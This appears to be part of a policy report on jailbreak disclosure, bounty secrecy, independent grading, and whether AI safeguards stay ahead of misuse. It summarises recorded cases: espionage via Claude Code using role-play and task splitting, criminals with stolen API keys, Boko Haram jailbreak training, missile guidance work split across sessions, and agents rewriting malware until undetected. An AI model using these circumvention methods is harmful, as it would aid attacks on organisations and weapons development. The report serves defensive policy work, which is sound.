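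#### Secrecy agreements

Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to reveal their findings without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed the problem. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one of these companies is allowed to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

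Researchers have good reasons to keep some details secret. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the developer has blocked it, anyone can use it. Publication can be dangerous even after a repair, because attackers can alter the published jailbreak and a retrained classifier may miss the new versions. The technique may also work on other companies' models or on open-weight models, whose developers cannot update copies already downloaded. Any weapon instructions that the model wrote also remain dangerous after the developer repairs the model.

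These reasons justify hiding prompts and harmful answers, but not hiding the fact that a jailbreak existed or how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this division. Researchers would keep the dangerous details secret but could publish a general account after a repair or a fixed waiting period. They could also tell governments and other affected companies privately. Anthropic's cyber channel already allows publication at an agreed time and reporting to other companies. Anthropic's public account of Amazon's technique explains what the jailbreak achieved without printing the prompts.

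Strict secrecy can also deter researchers from taking part. Some publish their jailbreaks on social media instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a potential participant who was reluctant to sign the agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty. When capable people stay away, a criminal is more likely to find a jailbreak before the developer learns of it.

#### Who grades the reports

Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. Gleave says that companies dispute the severity of even FAR.AI's findings and decide alone when to act on them, although FAR.AI tests models for several leading developers. Researchers have the opposite incentive, since a severe finding brings them more attention and sometimes more money. An independent grader would help correct both biases.

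On Anthropic's draft scale, a technique scores zero for discoverability if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. A secrecy agreement can therefore lower a jailbreak's rating. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but the rating could become too low as soon as someone else discovers the technique.

#### A shared clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading rules, accept reports all year and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. In the longer term, they propose an independent organisation that would receive each report, grade it and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. It would then give the companies a limited time to make repairs before the researcher could publish. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has done similar work for software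 flaws since 1988.

Parts of such a system already exist. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, announced in March 2025, and a progress update from February 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum's members to publish how much they use the agreement. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws directly to the CERT Coordination Center. It is at an early stage, and AI companies can choose whether to take part.

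## Whether defences stay ahead of offensive use

Safeguards on the best-protected models probably stop most casual misuse, and they have pushed some determined users onto weaker models. They have not stopped criminals and state-backed hackers from using AI in real attacks. Some of these attackers used jailbreaks, but others used stolen accounts or asked for help that the developer had chosen to allow.

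### Two tests for being ahead

A defence is ahead of an attacker if breaking it takes more effort or money than the model's help is worth to them, or if the developer stops them before they finish.

For the cost test, what matters is how much the protected model adds to the attacker's best alternative. An attempt isn't worth making if:

*chance of success × (value with the protected model − value with the best alternative) < cost of the attempt*

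Suppose a criminal expects to earn $20,000 using a protected model and $15,000 using a free one. The protected model is worth at most $5,000 more to the criminal, so a jailbreak that costs $6,000 isn't worthwhile. But the criminal can still earn $15,000 with the free model. A company can therefore make jailbreaking its own model unprofitable while the public remains almost as exposed as before.

For the time test, the developer also has to keep the attacker out. If an attacker works for *D* days before each ban and needs *R* days to regain access, the share of time with access is:

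*D / (D + R)*

An attacker who goes unnoticed for three weeks, loses access, and takes three days to regain it has access 88% of the time. If the developer notices after one day instead, that falls to 25%.

### How the answer depends on the attacker and the task

A curious user has little to gain and usually gives up after a few refusals. The ready-made attacks in FAR.AI's test all failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so jailbreaking these models probably takes more effort than it is worth to such users. A criminal group will spend more if it expects a profit, but it can also switch to a model that is easier to jailbreak. A state can pay experts to search for jailbreaks and replace any number of banned accounts, so neither the expense nor the bans are likely to deter it. It also has its own specialists, so it may gain less from each answer.

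An unreliable AI assistant can still be useful for cyberattacks because attackers can easily retry them. An attacker with an independent 10% chance of breaking into each of 30 organisations has a 96% chance of getting into at least one. A weapons project needs many steps to all be right. If it has 20 steps and the advice on each is correct 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 are correct is 36%. If the advice is correct 80% of the time, the chance is about 1%. Builders can correct mistakes they notice, but repeating a failed physical test takes much longer than rerunning a failed computer program.

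The developer also has more time to act against a weapons project than against a network intrusion. An intrusion can be over in hours, so even a same-day ban may come too late.

### Recorded misuse

Published cases of misuse are useful for learning how attackers got help and how others noticed. They can't show how common misuse is, because companies choose which cases to describe and don't know about the ones they missed.

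#### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

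The operators combined role-play with splitting. They claimed to work for security firms testing defences, and they gave Claude small tasks that each looked legitimate. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but the group had already broken into organisations by then. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It gave no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took.

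Claude's results were also unreliable. They sometimes included supposedly working passwords that did not work, or public information presented as an important discovery, so the operators had to check them.

#### Criminals and stolen access

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. About two thirds had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes similar bans on ChatGPT accounts that seemed to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups. These users were developing programs to steal passwords and control other people's computers.

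Outsiders found some cases because the criminals were careless. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who jailbroke Google's Gemini and used it for fraud and password theft from September 2025. The security company's researchers discovered him in May 2026 because he had left his systems exposed. He had cracked 29 website administrators' accounts and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets, but he seems to have made little money.

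Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Cisco's Talos security team of prompts that hackers had accidentally left online. The team found that hackers of every skill level mostly used closed models and easily got past the models' guardrails.

Many attackers don't pay for the models they misuse. The criminal Trend Micro found had 73 probably stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use a model and bill the key's owner. Another Russian-speaking criminal bought a Claude key from a reseller for $4 and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, went from posting jailbreak advice to selling an attack tool in three months. FAR.AI's cost estimates count the price of queries, so they can greatly overstate what someone with a stolen key spends.

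Stolen keys also make attackers harder to notice because their requests mix with the owner's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks. A lone French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month, targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. In another case, criminals went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

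#### Boko Haram

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram. They said both of its main factions had set up AI units that advised commanders on explosives, captured weapons and tactics. Foreign trainers had visited between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected members how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. When a chatbot refused, trained users worked around the restriction or asked the trainers for help. If a company blocked an account, they moved to another.

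Juelich published her findings in July 2026, about three years after the groups started using AI. The companies may have noticed some of the activity earlier, but blocking individual accounts did not end it.

Some of the requests were for general information and probably needed no jailbreak. Others concerned explosives and attack planning, which safeguards are supposed to block. Former members credited AI with more powerful bombs and better-coordinated attacks, but the study did not measure how much AI had helped. Some of the help was useless or harmful. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to learn motorcycle jumps and that 18 fighters died practising them.

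Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, thinks AI is more likely to improve what jihadist groups already do than to give them new weapons, according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. The most recent interviews took place in mid-2025, so they provide no evidence about Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

#### Weapons and biology

A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic reports that its safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group got others through by hiding its purpose and dividing the work among sessions. A test launch apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

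In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform also used models with weaker safeguards for biology requests that Claude would refuse.

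The classifiers were more successful with a researcher who was planning experiments on bird flu. They blocked such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest, exchanging thousands of messages with them over several weeks. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. It does not claim that this researcher, or the scientists in its other biology cases, intended harm.

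Two other researchers used Claude to redesign toxins and met little resistance. Anthropic had built its biology classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, but this work involved new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Neither researcher needed a jailbreak, so even a model immune to jailbreaks would have given the same help.

### The weakest-model problem

An attacker whom one model refuses can try another. If several models can do the job, the price that matters is the lowest:

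*attacker's cost = lowest cost of breaking any model that is capable enough*

If five capable models each cost $14,000 to break and a sixth costs $60, the attacker will pay the $60, and stronger safeguards on the other five would make no difference. FAR.AI found a gap this large between the leading models, and the platform for life scientists shows that people switch to another model when one refuses.

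When only one model is capable enough to help with an attack, its safeguards determine how hard that help is to get, at least until a less protected model catches up. Safeguards therefore matter most on the strongest models.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker who tries several models may be noticed before finding a weak one. Companies would be more likely to notice such attackers if they shared what they saw.

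#### Open-weight models

Developers can't monitor or ban someone who runs an open-weight model privately, but the best of these models trail the strongest closed ones by some months. Safeguards on a closed model can therefore delay public access to a dangerous ability, but not for long if open-weight developers keep catching up.

How much the delay helps depends on what defenders can do in that time. In cybersecurity, they can use the strongest models to find and repair software flaws before attackers have equally good tools. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but warned that defenders' opportunity may narrow. A delay of a few months helps much less in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

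Some attackers already combine the two kinds of model. Anthropic found a user in China who was using Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and who had connected the software to a model on a private network. But the hackers in the Talos study mostly used closed models, which suggests they still offered something the free alternatives did not. If so, better safeguards on closed models would still make hacking harder.

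#### Automated search

AI can also write and test jailbreaks, which lets an attacker make many more attempts with little extra work. Developers can search for jailbreaks in the same way, with better feedback and no risk of being banned. Monitors can detect an outside attacker's failed attempts, although an attacker with stolen API keys can spread those attempts across many accounts.

According to Anthropic, a Russian espionage group has already used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to keep rewriting it until it went undetected. The same method could work against a classifier if an attacker can make enough attempts. It would be harder against a hosted model, because the attacker has to send every attempt to the company trying to detect it.

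### What developers control

A developer can update a hosted model for every user at once and search its records for earlier misuse. Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have harmful uses.

Developers also decide who can use their strongest models. All but one of the misuse cases Anthropic described in September 2026 involved its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was an attempt at illicit distillation, or training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. One criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but none worked.

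This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Fable 5 was publicly available for only about nine weeks of the period and Anthropic could report only the misuse it had found.

### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can get past a model's safeguards and still produce a bad answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and compared the accuracy with that of the original model:

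*jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy*

Only attempts that produced an answer counted, so the tax measures the quality of the help and not how often the jailbreak worked.

One study tested eight jailbreaks on three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some attacks that rewrote the request reduced a model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while long prompts full of examples reduced it only slightly. The loss of accuracy was not consistently smaller for attacks that succeeded more often or for larger models, nor was it consistently larger for harder questions.

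To compare these losses with those on newer models, the table applies the same formula to the results from Anthropic and OpenAI described earlier.

| Model and test | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Accuracy with a jailbreak | Jailbreak tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, school mathematics, worst attack | 93.9% | about 8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4, hard science questions, two attacks designed to evade classifiers | 74.2% | 32.3% and 49% | 56% and 34% |
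| GPT-5.6 Sol, cybersecurity tasks, blocking switched off | 83.6% | 83.0% | 0.7% |

The tests differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that the tax now depends heavily on which defences the attacker has to get past. Developers can therefore count on the tax only if their classifiers force attackers to use clumsy disguises, as happened with Opus 4.

When a jailbreak makes a model's answers less accurate, this hinders some kinds of misuse more than others. A hacker can run a program, see whether it works, and ask the model for corrections. Someone following instructions for a biological weapon may not be able to tell which step is wrong.

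### A minimum standard for every model

FAR.AI addresses the weakest-model problem with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that every leading model should withstand. The list includes only attacks that other developers already defend against, so a company can't easily argue that the standard is impossible to meet. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the models they buy to meet the standard, and use it to decide which models to test most closely.

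A shared minimum could also reduce the commercial pressure to keep safeguards weak. According to OpenAI, the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and they can inconvenience legitimate users. Some of those users may move to a competitor that blocks less, but they would have less reason to switch if every company had to meet the same minimum.

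There are several objections:

- As with any fixed list of attacks, companies could train their models to pass. FAR.AI keeps some attacks secret and plans to make the standard harder over time, which should reduce this problem but won't remove it.
- A standard that counts only successful attacks would reward companies for blocking too much. It would need a limit on false positives as well.
- Procurement rules give a company no reason to improve if it doesn't sell to that government.
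- A developer could make an open-weight model pass the test before release, but users could then remove its safeguards.

International agreement could extend the standard to more companies. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the group used both American and Chinese chatbots, and that the study has led to calls for the two countries to act together. A rule that covered only American companies would leave DeepSeek as an alternative.

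These objections are good reasons not to treat the standard as proof of safety, but they don't justify leaving known weaknesses unfixed. Making the most easily jailbroken hosted models as resistant as their competitors would at least force attackers to spend more, settle for a less capable model or run one themselves. It would do little about stolen accounts or about help that companies deliberately let their models give.

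The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would also publish how often researchers find jailbreaks in each model, how serious they are and how long they take to fix. To judge whether a company passes the time test, outsiders would also need to know how long attackers work before the company notices them and how soon they return after a ban.
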